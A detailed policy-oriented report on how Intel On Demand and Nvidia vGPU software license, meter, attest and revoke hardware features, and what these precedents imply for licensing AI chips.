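3. The requester sends a challenge containing a fresh random number. The hardware signs its response with its private key, and the requester checks the signature. This shows that the hardware holds the private key and isn't replaying an old answer.
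4. The requester asks for measurements. The hardware returns two hashes, one of the memory region that stores the state certificate and one of the region that stores the meter certificate. The requester can ask for a signature on these as well, if the hardware has indicated that it supports this.

The hashes don't reveal any counters, so the seller also needs the meter certificate itself. Let *C* be the copy that the customer sends, *h* the hash from the hardware, *N* the seller's random number, *p* the hardware's public key and σ the signature. Leaving out some other signed data, the seller checks that

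SHA-384(*C*) = *h* and

Verify(*p*, (*N*, *h*), σ) = valid.

The edited copy fails the first check because its hash is different. If the customer also replaces *h* with the hash of the edited copy, the second check fails. This assumes that the certificate matches the stored region byte for byte, or that the seller knows how to reconstruct the region. Intel's documents don't cover that detail.

A customer with two servers might try to answer with the idle server's record. The signature would be genuine, but the record would contain the wrong PPIN.

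If the seller chooses *N* itself and checks the signature on its own computers, it doesn't need to trust the operating system that passes the messages along. It must still trust whoever vouches for the hardware's key, presumably Intel, although the public documents don't name the authority at the top of the certificate chain.

More than a year after the processors launched, Box (2024), in *[PATCH V2 1/3] platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, was still proposing a way for Linux programs to exchange SPDM messages with the hardware. The accompanying command-line tool could fetch the certificate chain or its hash, but could not send a challenge or request measurements. A provider could have written its own software or worked through the server's management controller. HPE, Lenovo and phoenixNAP don't seem to have said whether they checked signed records.

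### What a remote party learns

If every check succeeds, a remote company knows that the processor is genuine On Demand hardware. It also knows which licenses the processor holds, how long it has had power and how much time each metered feature has accumulated.

The usage record doesn't show which program used the feature, for whom, or on what data. Only more frequent readings could show whether 120 hours of use came in one stretch or in short bursts throughout the month. The record also doesn't show where the processor was, or whether it was working alone or with a thousand others. The two hashes cover stored licenses and counters, so they don't show which firmware or operating system the machine was running, even though Intel's documentation calls them "firmware measurements".

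This is a sensible amount to disclose for billing. A bank can prove how long it used an encryption accelerator without showing Intel anything it encrypted. Someone checking whether a company is training a large AI model would need more information.

### From seconds to computation

People usually measure the size of an AI training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Intel's meter counts seconds, and a processor can do very different amounts of work in a second. If a chip can perform at most *R* operations per second and its counter shows *t* seconds, the meter establishes only that

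operations ≤ *R* × *t*.

An imaginary AI chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a counter reading of 648,000 seconds has performed at most 6.48 × 10²⁰ operations. It would have performed about 5.8 × 10²⁰ at an average of 90% of its peak, and about 6.5 × 10¹⁹, a ninth as many, at 10%. The counter reading would be the same in both cases. If the counter measures enabled time, the chip may have performed no operations.

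An upper limit can still be useful. Suppose a rule applies to training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. A company with 100 of these chips would need more than three years at full speed to reach that total, so the time record alone could show it had stayed below the threshold. A company with 10,000 chips could get there in under 12 days. After that, its time record would be consistent with either a prohibited training run or ordinary work serving customers, and an inspector would need a count of operations or evidence about the programs.

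Lenovo's electricity readings would have the advantage of generally rising when a chip works harder. But they would include the power used by the rest of the server, and they wouldn't give a number of operations. Intel's counters probably never covered AI arithmetic, since AMX wasn't among the features that On Demand licensed.

### No documented stop at a quota

A meter can also enforce a limit if the chip compares its count with an allowance and stops when the allowance runs out. Some proposals for AI permits work this way, with an allowance in clock cycles. Intel's public documents describe no such mechanism. A license can be metered, but its published fields include no maximum number of seconds, and the firmware ignores the reserved space where a seller might have put one. The meter certificate has no field for a remaining balance. The processor has thresholds for failed authentications,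 installations and memory wear, but none for use.

Intel had considered turning features off remotely. *Software Defined Silicon Implementation and Management* (Bartfai-Walcott, 2022), a patent application, describes a chip that activates or deactivates features according to a license it receives over a network. A seller could read such a chip's meter, see that a customer had used up its allowance and send a license that switched the feature off. The seller would have to decide to do this and get the license to the chip, whereas a chip with a built-in quota would stop even if nobody could reach it. The documented product had no command for removing a license, so to cut off a customer who hadn't paid, a provider would probably have shut down the whole server.

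## How Nvidia issues and enforces vGPU licenses

Nvidia usually lends a vGPU license for a limited time. A virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, borrows a license over the network when it starts. It renews the license while it runs and gives it back when it shuts down. A VM that can't get a license starts normally but slows down later.

The owner of a licensed AI chip would also have to keep renewing a permit. In that respect Nvidia's system is a closer precedent than Intel's, where a purchased license seems to have stayed on the processor indefinitely. But Nvidia issues its licenses to VMs, and none of the installation steps writes anything to the GPU. Software inside the VM requests the license and reduces performance if it doesn't get one.

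### What the licenses cover

Nvidia sells three licenses for graphics and office work and one for computation. The type of vGPU determines which license a VM needs:

| License | Intended use | Type of vGPU |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Applications (vApps) | Programs or shared desktops that run on a server and appear on the user's screen | A-series |
| Virtual PC (vPC) | A complete office desktop with a browser and video | B-series |
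| RTX Virtual Workstation (vWS) | Design, simulation and other professional graphics | Q-series or B-series |
| vGPU for Compute | AI and other calculations | C-series |

The letter is part of the vGPU's name. For example, an H100-80C is a compute vGPU with 80 GB of an H100's memory. The software automatically requests the right license for the vGPU's type.

Nvidia prices the three graphics licenses per concurrent user, according to Lenovo Press, which publishes Lenovo's product guides. A company with 500 employees therefore needs 200 licenses if at most 200 employees are logged in at once. It can subscribe for one to five years or buy permanent licenses.

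Nvidia also requires a license for graphics work on a whole physical GPU, whether the customer gives the GPU to one VM (pass-through) or uses it on a server without VMs (bare metal). The type of license determines the number and resolution of displays the GPU can drive. According to Nvidia's licensing guide for release 20 of the vGPU software, a vWS license allows two displays of 7680×4320 pixels, while a vApps license on Windows allows one of 1280×1024, about 2% as many pixels in total.

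### AI work and Nvidia AI Enterprise

Nvidia sells vGPU for Compute as part of AI Enterprise, a package of AI software, drivers and technical support. Administrators who check a license still see vGPU for Compute's earlier name, Virtual Compute Server. AI Enterprise includes only the compute type of license, not the graphics ones, as a customer planning to use H200 NVL cards learned on Nvidia's developer forum in *Does NVIDIA AI Enterprise include vWS, vPC, or vApps licenses*.

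A customer needs one AI Enterprise license for every GPU in a server that runs any of the package's software. Nvidia offers subscriptions, hourly payment through cloud marketplaces, and permanent licenses with five years of support. Some cards come with a subscription, which lasts five years for the H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL. The customer activates it with the card's serial number, and it starts 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server maker. The serial number ties the subscription to one physical GPU, but only as a purchase record. Nvidia doesn't describe the GPU itself checking whether its subscription is active.

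Ordinary use of a data-center GPU for AI doesn't require any of this. Nvidia tells AI Enterprise customers that they need its license system only if they use the vGPU for Compute drivers. According to Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clouds, a company doesn't need a license to run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computation on GPUs, on bare metal or on a whole GPU passed through to a VM. Rafay adds that the company does need a license if it also runs AI Enterprise's own software on these machines, but that only the contract enforces this.

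Developers of large AI models generally train them on whole GPUs, so they have little reason to use vGPU licenses on their biggest clusters. According to Rafay, some of Nvidia's hardware for large AI systems, namely the GH200 and GB200, doesn't support vGPUs. Nvidia's vGPU licensing shows that a vendor can make AI computation on its chips depend on a renewable license. But customers have accepted this only for GPUs they choose to virtualize, and they can avoid the license by using the same GPUs whole.

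### From the purchase to a working VM

Suppose that an engineering firm buys 100 vWS licenses. Nvidia's guide to its License System, the software that distributes licenses to VMs, describes the following steps:

1. The purchase appears as an entitlement on the Nvidia Licensing Portal, a website where customers manage their licenses.
2. The firm's administrator creates a license server on the portal and allots licenses to it. Despite the name, this is a set of licenses and not a computer. The firm could create one with 60 licenses for its head office and another with 40 for a branch.
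3. The administrator connects each license server to a service instance, the program that actually lends out the licenses. A Cloud License Service (CLS) instance runs on Nvidia's portal, and a Delegated License Service (DLS) instance runs on the customer's own premises.
4. The administrator generates a client configuration token and copies it to the VMs. This small file identifies the service instance and the license server that a VM should use.
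5. When a VM starts, Nvidia's licensing software inside it sends a request containing data from the token. If a license is available, the service instance lends it to the VM.

A VM that has a token still has to borrow a license each time it starts. The token works for 12 years by default. Many VMs can use the same token, and an administrator can keep a single copy in a shared network folder.

The Cloud License Service (CLS) is easier to set up than the Delegated License Service (DLS) because Nvidia runs it and the licenses are already on Nvidia's licensing portal. A DLS instance has no connection to the portal, so the administrator has to register it, download a file containing the license server, and upload the file to the instance. On an isolated network, the administrator can register the instance by typing its name, description and identification number into the portal from another computer.

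DLS is an interesting model for AI permits because Nvidia delegates the decisions about individual VMs. In the example, Nvidia issues one file for 60 licenses, and the firm's own computer assigns them to VMs. Files downloaded under release 3.4 or later of the License System are valid for three years. A regulator using a similar arrangement wouldn't need to contact every chip, but the data center's owner would control the computer that distributed the permits.

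If an administrator restores an old snapshot of a DLS instance after a failed upgrade, the instance can detect the change and stop generating configuration tokens. The administrator then has to fetch a reset file from the portal. Nvidia doesn't explain the purpose of this check, but a restored copy might otherwise let a customer lend the same licenses twice.

Other parts of the design favor the customer. An administrator can group up to nine DLS instances so that another takes over if the active one fails. When all of a customer's licenses are in use, the service can temporarily lend up to 10% more, so the firm with 100 licenses could briefly run 110 VMs.

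### Renewing and returning a lease

A VM can request a lease of a particular length, within limits that the administrator sets. If it requests *q* and the limits are *L*min and *L*max, it receives a lease of

*L* = min(max(*q*, *L*min), *L*max).

If a license can last from one to seven days, a VM that requests an hour gets one day, and a VM that requests a month gets seven. A VM that doesn't request a length gets the default.

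The VM tries to renew well before the lease ends. If the administrator sets the renewal period to a fraction *r* of the lease length *L*, the VM tries after *rL*, which leaves (1 − *r*)*L* to fix the problem when an attempt fails. In Nvidia's example of a one-day lease with a 20% renewal period, the VM contacts the service every 4.8 hours, leaving 19.2 hours to repair a failed connection. With a seven-day lease and the same fraction, it would contact the service every 33.6 hours and have 5.6 days left after a failure.

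A longer lease protects the customer from outages, but it also lets a VM run for longer after the vendor or administrator decides to stop renewing the lease. An AI permit would involve the same tradeoff.

According to *Licensing*, a page in Nvidia's vGPU for Compute documentation, a VM that already has a license keeps full capability for seven days after it loses contact with its license service. This is the default for CLS, and DLS customers can change it. Leases can be much shorter, though. In the page's sample status report, the license for a VM with an H100 vGPU expires the following day.

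By default, a VM returns its license when it shuts down. An administrator can instead have the VM borrow a license when a user logs in and return it at logout, which suits a company that leaves its VMs running overnight. Another setting lets VMs keep their licenses while they are off. Nvidia (2025) warns that an abrupt shutdown can leave a license checked out for seven days, and Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* describes requests failing because two clocks differ by more than 10 minutes.

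The service instance keeps a history of leases, which the administrator can export as a spreadsheet. It shows when each VM borrowed and returned each license, but not how hard the GPU worked. Intel's meter produced a record that a seller could check remotely, whereas Nvidia presents its history mainly as a way for customers to plan how many licenses they need. A DLS instance stores the history on the customer's own computer and deletes all of it if disk space runs low.

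### Machines without a network

Since release 15 of the vGPU software, Nvidia has offered node-locked licenses for VMs that can't reach even a DLS instance. Each license is a file that works on one machine.

To get a license file, the administrator enters the VM's MAC address, the identifier of its network adapter, on a license server's page. The License System generates a file for each address and an index matching files to VMs. The administrator then copies each file to its VM and restarts the VM.

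By default, the administrator must install each file within a year, a deadline that Nvidia says prevents misuse of unused files. Once the file is installed, the license works until the customer's entitlement expires. The installation deadline resembles the start window in Intel's patent application.

Node-locked licensing is the part of Nvidia's system that most resembles offline licensing for AI chips, because a person can carry the license to the machine as a file. Its main weakness is that it identifies a VM by its MAC address, which, unlike Intel's PPIN, is a setting that whoever manages the VM can usually change.

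### What happens without a license

Nvidia's software lets an unlicensed VM run at full capability for 20 minutes. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16 gives exact figures for what happens next with the graphics products. The rules for vGPU for Compute are different:

| Time since the VM started | Graphics products, release 16 | vGPU for Compute, current rules |
|---|---|---|
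| Up to 20 minutes | Full capability | Full capability |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second; CUDA programs run slower | Computing performance falls to an idle level |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second; CUDA calls fail; limits on GPU resources prevent some programs from working | Performance stays at an idle level |

In release 20, performance still drops after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours, but the guide no longer gives the size of either reduction. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, a help page for the company's control panel, lists the same final restrictions as the release 16 guide, including the cap of 3 frames per second, but omits the intermediate cap of 15. That cap may therefore have changed in release 20. Nvidia has since moved on to release 21, according to its documentation index from November 2026.

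Suppose an engineer's workstation VM starts at 9:00 on Monday with a configuration token that points to a service instance that no longer exists. Under the release 16 schedule, the engineer can work normally at first, perhaps rotating a 3D model at 60 frames per second. At 9:20, the software limits the VM to 15 frames per second. The model then moves jerkily, but the engineer can still use it.

If nobody fixes the token, the limit falls to 3 frames per second at 9:00 on Tuesday. Each image then stays on screen for a third of a second, which makes the workstation almost useless for 3D design. A CUDA simulation that was already running slowly now fails.

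A VM that runs AI calculations on vGPU for Compute loses nearly all its computing speed at the first deadline. Suppose it starts an eight-hour job at 9:00 and can't get a license. By 9:20 it has done 20 minutes of work, about 4% of the job, and then it almost stops. Nvidia doesn't say how much computation an "idle level" allows. If the administrator repairs the connection at 11:00, the VM returns to full speed immediately, but it still has 7 hours and 40 minutes of work left, so it finishes at about 18:40 instead of 17:00.

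Nvidia's page on vGPU for Compute says that software enforces the license. A more general page in the AI Enterprise documentation seems to contradict this, saying that the package's software runs with or without a valid connection to a license server, so that connection problems don't disturb users. That probably refers to the AI software in the package, not the vGPU drivers. The passage may also be out of date, since it mentions counting licenses per CPU, and Nvidia now counts them per GPU.

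The initial 20 minutes at full capability give a VM time to connect to the network and obtain a license, and users shouldn't notice a brief fault during that period. They also give an administrator time to fix a mistake. For an AI permit, this period would be a loophole if an owner could repeat it. According to the release 16 guide, the schedule begins when the VM starts and loads its driver, so a restart presumably allows another 20 minutes at full capability.

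### Where only the contract applies

Nvidia requires a license for some uses, but its software doesn't check for one. Nvidia says it enforces these requirements only through the end-user license agreement, the contract that customers accept to use the software.

| Use | License required | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A-series vGPU | vApps | Software for one user, contract for the others |
| B-series vGPU | vPC or vWS | Software |
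| Q-series vGPU | vWS | Software |
| C-series vGPU | AI Enterprise | Software |
| Whole GPU for professional graphics | vWS | Software |
| Whole GPU for ordinary PC applications | vApps | Contract only |
| Microsoft RemoteFX, an older way to share a GPU | vPC | Contract only |

Under the A-series rule, a customer can be required to buy many more licenses than the software checks for. If 30 people use programs on one server through a single A-series vGPU, the customer must buy 30 vApps licenses. The software requires only one, so Nvidia relies on the contract for the other 29.

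Where Nvidia relies only on the contract, the VM doesn't borrow a license. `nvidia-smi`, Nvidia's status command, still shows the product as licensed, whether the customer has paid for 50 licenses or none. An inspector therefore couldn't rely on that status and would need a signed statement from hardware or a record of purchases.

For a whole GPU, the administrator enters a number in Nvidia's Linux configuration file for the license that the machine needs, such as 2 for vWS. The release 16 guide says to enter 0 for vApps, and a comment in the file describes 0 as the "unlicensed state". The setting for vApps on a whole GPU therefore appears to tell the software not to request a license.

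Nvidia's software depends partly on the customer's description of the work. A customer who declares professional graphics needs a vWS license. One who declares ordinary PC applications needs no license, but the GPU then supports only one low-resolution display, which gives graphics users a reason to declare their work honestly. The display limit wouldn't discourage someone who only wanted to run calculations, but Nvidia doesn't require a vGPU license for calculations on a whole GPU.

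The contract can also make distinctions that would be hard to check in software. Nvidia's vGPU terms limit vApps users to applications and desktops shared through a remote session, while the other licenses sold per concurrent user allow full virtual desktops. To enforce this limit technically, Nvidia would have to examine how each customer had set up its desktops.

### How enforcement changed

Nvidia's current approach is milder than its original one. The company first sold vGPUs under the name GRID. Nvidia's *GRID Licensing*, an early guide, covers the Tesla M6 and M60, two data-center cards from 2015. An unlicensed vGPU on these cards ran at reduced capability from the start, with a maximum screen resolution of 1280×1024, a maximum frame rate of 3 frames per second, and a software limit on its share of the GPU's resources. The guide is undated, but a version with the same document number,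 Nvidia's *GRID Licensing* (2016), accompanied GRID 4.1 in November 2016.

At least one other GRID release, by contrast, ran unlicensed VMs at full capability and only warned users that the VM had failed to get a license. It is unclear why Nvidia did this or for how long.

By release 5, in 2017, Nvidia already distinguished between uses for which its software enforced licensing and uses covered only by the contract. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 8, from 2019, a VM borrows a license when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

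Nvidia had introduced the gradual loss of performance by release 13, from 2021. Its guide to that release gives the same schedule as the guide to release 16, capping an unlicensed user at 15 frames per second after 20 minutes and 3 after 24 hours. The early GRID guide also had a graphics cap of 3 frames per second, but it applied immediately.

Nvidia replaced its system for distributing licenses over the same period. Release 13 was the first to support the new Nvidia License System, with its CLS and DLS instances. Customers could keep using the older license servers for a while, but they had to move their licenses to the new system to use drivers from release 15 (December 2022) onward, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software R525 for Microsoft Windows Server Release Notes*.

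Nvidia made all these changes in software, without replacing customers' GPUs. A regulator might want the same flexibility to adjust a grace period or tighten a limit after AI chips are sold. A chip that enforced its permit in fixed circuitry would be harder to tamper with, but its designers would have to choose many of those rules before manufacturing it.

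## How permission ends: expiry, revocation, transfer and failure

A licensed feature can stop working because the issuer revokes the license or refuses to renew it, because the user returns the license or moves it to another machine, or because part of the licensing system fails. A company that sells office desktops mostly needs to get licenses back when users finish with them. A government that found a smuggled AI chip would want to disable it, or at least know that its license would soon expire.

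Intel's and Nvidia's public documents cover these cases unevenly:

| How permission ends | Intel On Demand, one-time license | Nvidia vGPU, borrowed license |
|---|---|---|
| Order to revoke | No documented command | No documented order that reaches a running VM |
| Refusal to renew | Nothing to renew | The lease runs out |
| Return or transfer | Possible in principle, with no documented procedure | The VM returns the license at shutdown, and another VM can borrow it |
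| System failure | No effect, since the license is in the processor | No effect until the lease runs out |

### Intel's activations had no end date

Intel's one-time licenses had no expiry date, but Intel's documentation contains some signs that they might be removable. It describes the validity bit, a license count that only rises, and the possibility of moving a license to another processor. These would be consistent if removing a license left its record on the processor but cleared the validity bit. Intel doesn't document a way to clear the bit, although a specially written activation file might have done it. It is unclear whether Intel or the server makers ever offered to withdraw or transfer a license.

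Each license names one processor's PPIN, so the seller has to sign a new license to transfer a feature to another processor. The seller should first confirm that the feature has stopped working on the old processor. Otherwise, the customer gets two activations for the price of one. On Demand had most of the parts for this. The old processor could mark its license invalid and prove the change through attestation, and the seller could then issue a license with the same ID and the new processor's PPIN.

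That wouldn't help a customer whose processor had failed, and failure is probably the most common reason to want a transfer. A failed processor can't sign a statement about its licenses, so the seller would have to trust the customer or ask for the processor back.

An activation stored in a processor moves with the processor. Someone who bought a used Xeon with QuickAssist activated should have been able to use QuickAssist without a new license. This is convenient for people who trade in used servers, but a permanent permit stored in an AI chip would also keep working after the chip was smuggled.

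### Ending an Nvidia lease

Nvidia doesn't tie a vGPU license to a particular GPU, so a customer can retire one VM and use its license for another. The buyer of a used Nvidia card doesn't receive the previous owner's vGPU licenses. Nvidia's terms also bar customers from selling or transferring its on-premises license software.

A VM that doesn't return its license keeps it until the lease runs out. According to Nvidia's client guide, a VM can request a lease of between 10 minutes and seven days (10,080 minutes), and the default is one day. Other Nvidia documents, including the page on vGPU for Compute, give seven days as the usual period, so the default may depend on the product or its version.

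An administrator who wants to cut off a VM can disable its license server, which then stops lending licenses. But Nvidia doesn't describe any message that would make a running VM give up a license it already has. The service also caches a VM's authorization, for one hour by default and for up to 24 hours if the administrator chooses, so blocking that authorization might not immediately stop the VM from borrowing again.

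Administrators can also forcibly release a lease, which makes the license available to other VMs. Nvidia presents this as a remedy for VMs that someone deleted without shutting them down. The guide doesn't specify whether a VM that is still running would slow down after losing its lease. If it didn't, an administrator could give its license to a second VM and run both at full capability.

That may be why Nvidia limits forced releases. A customer with 100 licenses can release 10 individual leases a day, and can release leases in bulk five times before having to reset the limit through Nvidia's licensing portal. Nvidia sets no such limit for node-locked licenses, the files that work on one offline machine. Releasing one of these makes the license available again on the server, but the server cannot notify the offline machine.

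The client configuration token lasts 12 years by default, and version 4.0.0 of the License System lets administrators create tokens that never expire. Nvidia notes that the token's life doesn't change the length of a lease or of the customer's entitlement, so it has little effect on how quickly permission ends.

### Why nobody can recall a disconnected license server

A Delegated License Service (DLS) instance runs on the customer's premises with no connection to Nvidia's portal, so it doesn't receive changes that Nvidia or the customer makes to the portal's records. It can keep lending licenses from the file it has.

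Nvidia's licensing portal doesn't let an administrator detach a license server from a cloud instance while VMs are using its licenses. The portal does allow this with a DLS instance, because it can't detect whether any VMs hold licenses. The administrator can also delete the DLS instance from the portal and get all its licenses back, which Nvidia offers as a way to recover from a failed instance. If the instance hasn't failed, it presumably keeps working.

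Files from release 3.4 onward expire three years after download, so the customer eventually needs a new one, which Nvidia can refuse to provide. In version 4.0.0, the customer must tick a box acknowledging this limit before downloading the file. It is unclear whether older files ever expire, since the portal shows no validity period for them.

Suppose a company downloads a file on January 1, 2027, and Nvidia decides on March 1 to stop serving the company. The file remains valid until January 1, 2030, so the company could keep running licensed VMs for another two years and 10 months. A subscription that ended earlier should stop the VMs sooner, but a company with permanent licenses would have the full period.

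An AI permit system that used local license servers would face the same problem. The regulator could make the files expire sooner, but someone would then have to carry new ones to the data center more often.

### The longest delay before a stop

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose an issuer decides at time *T* to stop a machine and issues nothing more to it. Let *E* be the time when the machine's last valid credential expires, and *G* the grace period during which it works without one. The machine should stop after a delay of at most

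*D* = (*E* − *T*) + *G*.

If the issuer renewed the credential just before making its decision, *E* − *T* equals the credential's full lifetime. With a local license server, the delays can add up. A DLS instance might lend a seven-day license on the last day of its three-year file, and Nvidia doesn't say whether that license would end early.

The table gives the longest delay in each case. For Nvidia, it counts the first loss of performance as the stop and allows one 20-minute grace period:

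| Arrangement | Longest life of the credential | Grace period | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud lease of 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cloud lease of one day | 24 hours | 20 minutes | 24 hours 20 minutes |
| Cloud lease of seven days | 7 days | 20 minutes | 7 days 20 minutes |
| DLS instance with seven-day leases | 3 years + 7 days | 20 minutes | 3 years, 7 days and 20 minutes |
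| Node-locked file on a five-year subscription | 5 years | 20 minutes | 5 years 20 minutes |
| Intel one-time activation | Unlimited | None | Unlimited |

The limit holds only if the owner can't repeat the grace period by restarting the machine.

When an issuer stops renewing a machine's lease, the minimum wait before the lease expires depends on how early the machine renews. In Nvidia's example of a one-day lease with a 20% renewal period, a VM that renews on schedule always has at least 19.2 hours left, so the issuer must wait at least that long.

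The issuer could also send a stop order whenever a machine connects, which would shorten the wait without weakening the VM's protection against outages. In this example, a connected VM would receive the order within 4.8 hours. An owner could avoid the order by unplugging the network, but the lease would still run out.

Short leases also mean more traffic. With a 20% renewal period, 10,000 VMs send about 0.6 renewal requests a second on one-day leases and about 83 on 10-minute leases. Computers can handle that easily, but keeping the license service running is harder, since a VM with a 10-minute lease may have only eight minutes left when the service fails.

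### Failures that hit paying customers

Nvidia deliberately refuses license requests when two clocks differ by more than 10 minutes, because an owner who can turn back a clock may be able to extend a license. Nvidia says a common cause of the error is a computer that fails to adjust for daylight saving time, but lists the issue as "Not a bug".

Suppose the clocks change at 2:00 a.m. on a Sunday and the license server doesn't adjust. Its clock is now an hour off, six times the permitted difference. VMs with one-day leases can't renew on Sunday, so their leases run out by early Monday. Staff arrive to find their workstations unlicensed, although the company has paid for every license.

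The check detects when one clock is wrong, so an honest mistake can cause an outage. But a customer with a DLS instance controls both clocks and could pass this check by deliberately changing them by the same amount.

#### Licenses that don't come back

Customers can also run out of licenses when VMs fail to return them. Nvidia gives the example of automated test systems, which constantly create and destroy VMs and don't always shut them down properly.

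If a company loses *k* VMs a day this way and each lease has *L* days left, about *kL* licenses will be unavailable at any time. A test system that loses 20 VMs a day with seven-day leases would tie up 140 licenses. A company with 100 licenses, plus the 10 extra that Nvidia temporarily allows, would run out in less than six days. One-day leases would reduce the number unavailable to about 20.

Ordinary office desktops can have the same problem. Some companies create a fresh VM for each user and delete it at logout. Nvidia's *When a licensed client deployed by using VMware instant clone technology* warns that these VMs don't return their licenses, so the license server can run out. Nvidia suggests reusing MAC addresses for new VMs, so that the license service can recognize an address that already has a license and release the old license before issuing a new one.

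Luk (2021) found no way to release a stuck license by hand on the older on-premises license server. The recommended solutions were to shorten the lease or remove all the licenses allocated to the desktops. Nvidia has since added forced release, but its daily limit is too low for the test system above. An administrator could release only 10 of the 20 licenses lost each day, leaving about 70 stuck after a week.

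A shorter lease doesn't always solve the problem. On VMware's forum, a customer named Pascal reported using eight-hour leases and still seeing duplicate machine names on the server and more licenses in use than the company had. Crashes could explain this, since Nvidia warns that the server may issue a second license to a VM that comes back from a crash with a different MAC address. Nvidia's documentation from November 2026 still lists the clock error, the forced power-offs and the deleted desktops as known issues.

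#### When the license server is down

An outage of the license service affects machines that are starting up before it affects machines that are already running. Suppose a company's 100 desktop VMs return their licenses every evening, and the service fails at 8:00 the next morning. Everyone logs in at 9:00, and all the desktops slow down at 9:20. A company that leaves its VMs running with one-day leases might not notice the failure until the following day.

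Customers can run a backup DLS instance, which takes over when the main one stops responding, loses its database or runs short of memory. But if there are only two instances and one fails, the other has no backup until somebody repairs the failed one.

Planned maintenance can also interrupt licensing. A DLS instance can keep lending licenses during some upgrades. For a major new version, however, a customer with a single instance has to move its data to a new one, and the old instance lends no licenses in the meantime. Customers with several instances may see brief failures while they rebuild the group, and Nvidia says some VMs may need a restart afterward.

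Nvidia's software recovers from short interruptions by itself. A sample log in the client guide shows a VM failing to reach its license server six times and then getting a license, within 71 seconds. After a longer outage, users may have to restart programs they opened while the GPU was slow.

Administrators may get little warning of a failure. Nvidia can send email alerts about licensing problems, but only to customers who set them up. According to Nvidia's guide to release 16, customers can also turn off the pop-up messages that tell users about failed renewals and expired licenses. A company that turns these messages off to avoid bothering its staff may first hear about a failure when someone complains that a workstation is slow.

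### Who pays for a mistake

A licensing system that lets a product keep running without a license will more often allow use by people who haven't paid, which mostly hurts the vendor, while one that stops the product immediately will more often wrongly cut off paying customers.

Wrongly stopping GPUs rarely costs the same as wrongly letting them run without a license. Suppose a company rents out 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each, of which $0.50 pays for the license (both prices are invented). If the license system wrongly stops all of them for an hour, the company loses $3,000 in rent, and its customers may lose unfinished work. If the system wrongly lets them run without licenses for an hour, the vendor loses at most $500.

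Nvidia's 20-minute grace period is a compromise under which Nvidia bears the loss from shorter faults and the customer bears most of the loss from longer ones. Nvidia's documentation limits its liability for these products to what its terms of sale provide, and makes customers responsible for deciding whether a product suits their needs. Customers who haven't negotiated better terms probably can't expect Nvidia to pay for a day of lost work.

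Intel's one-time licenses avoided most of these problems because an activated accelerator didn't depend on a server that could fail. The customer's main risk was at installation, when a wrong file or full memory could delay the upgrade. The drawback for Intel was that it apparently had no way to switch the feature off later.

If an AI permit system let the wrong chip run, the result could be a prohibited training run rather than a lost fee, so a regulator would want shorter grace periods than Nvidia allows. But owners would still bear the losses from wrongful stops, and those losses would be larger because the permit would control the whole chip. Owners would have good reason to demand backup servers, a quick way to appeal, and compensation for errors that weren't their fault.

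The chip can't easily distinguish an outage from an owner unplugging the cable, so any time the designers allow for genuine failures is also available to owners who disconnect it on purpose.

### When the vendor ends the program

Intel has abandoned On Demand, and the effect on customers should depend on what they already have. A processor with a one-time license has everything it needs to keep the feature on, because the documented check doesn't involve contacting Intel. A customer who has paid for a license but not yet installed it still needs the seller's website to generate the file. If an activated processor fails, its replacement has a different PPIN and needs a new license, which the customer can get only if someone still issues them.

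If a pay-per-use provider stopped reading the meter, the feature would presumably keep working without a bill, since the meter has no documented cutoff. The provider's own contract would determine whether the customer was allowed to use it.

Nvidia also ended a licensing system, but it kept the product. Its older license servers continued to lend licenses until customers pointed their VMs to the replacement system, so customers could test the new system before switching.

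If Nvidia shut down its entire current licensing system, VMs that borrow licenses from the cloud would lose performance within about a week. Companies with DLS instances could continue until their license files expired, for up to three years. Even a company with permanent licenses would then need a new file from a portal that no longer existed. Nvidia could prevent this by releasing a final driver without the license check.

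If chips checked their permits in hardware, a new driver couldn't remove the check. If the issuer closed, the chips would stop for good when their last permits ran out, unless someone signed a final permit with no expiry date. The issuer would need to arrange this before it closed, while it still had the signing key and a list of the chips.

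## Customer resistance, and why Intel's program ended while Nvidia's continued

Intel stopped maintaining the public software for On Demand less than three years after the first processors that used it went on sale. Intel never published how many customers bought a license. Nvidia has charged for vGPU software for about a decade and still releases new versions. Customers of both companies complained, so complaints alone don't explain why only Nvidia's program continued.

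### From a Linux patch to an archived repository

Intel's plan became public on September 24, 2021, more than a year before the processors went on sale, when Box sent Linux kernel developers a driver for activating processor features by license (Box, 2021, *Documentation*). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, replied within nine hours.

Kroah-Hartman's main worry was that the driver didn't check for On Demand hardware before it ran. Box answered that Linux would load it only on machines with the right component, but Kroah-Hartman pointed out that someone could still load it by hand on the wrong machine, where it could break things. He also asked for documentation and for the tests that Intel said it had. He wanted Intel to connect the driver to a different part of the kernel, and Intel later did.

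In December 2021 Greg KH followed a link to Intel's public repository for the project and found no code there. Box (2021), in *platform/x86*, explained that the repository held only documentation so far, but that a sample program sent with the driver could install real licenses on a production system. Greg KH (2021), in *platform/x86*, replied that Intel should then move the program into the kernel's own collection of tools.

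*Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), a version of the driver sent in February 2022, included the tool and the tests. By then the maintainers' complaints were small, such as an out-of-date version number and a missing list of changes. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Pay-As-You-Go CPU Feature Gets Launch Window* quoted another maintainer, Hans de Goede of Red Hat, who planned to add the driver to Linux 5.18 if nobody found a major problem. These reviews dealt with the quality of the code, so the maintainers' acceptance of the driver doesn't mean they liked the business model.

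Intel announced the name On Demand in November 2022. In December, Phoronix reported that Intel had renamed the driver to match and that prices were still unknown. Intel released the processors in January 2023. According to HPCwire, On Demand was supported on 36 of the 52 new models, which cost between $624 and $10,710.

Customers then had to wait for the server makers. Intel had named Lenovo among the first providers, but Lenovo Press's *What's New August 2023* (2023) announced the upgrades nearly seven months after the processors launched.

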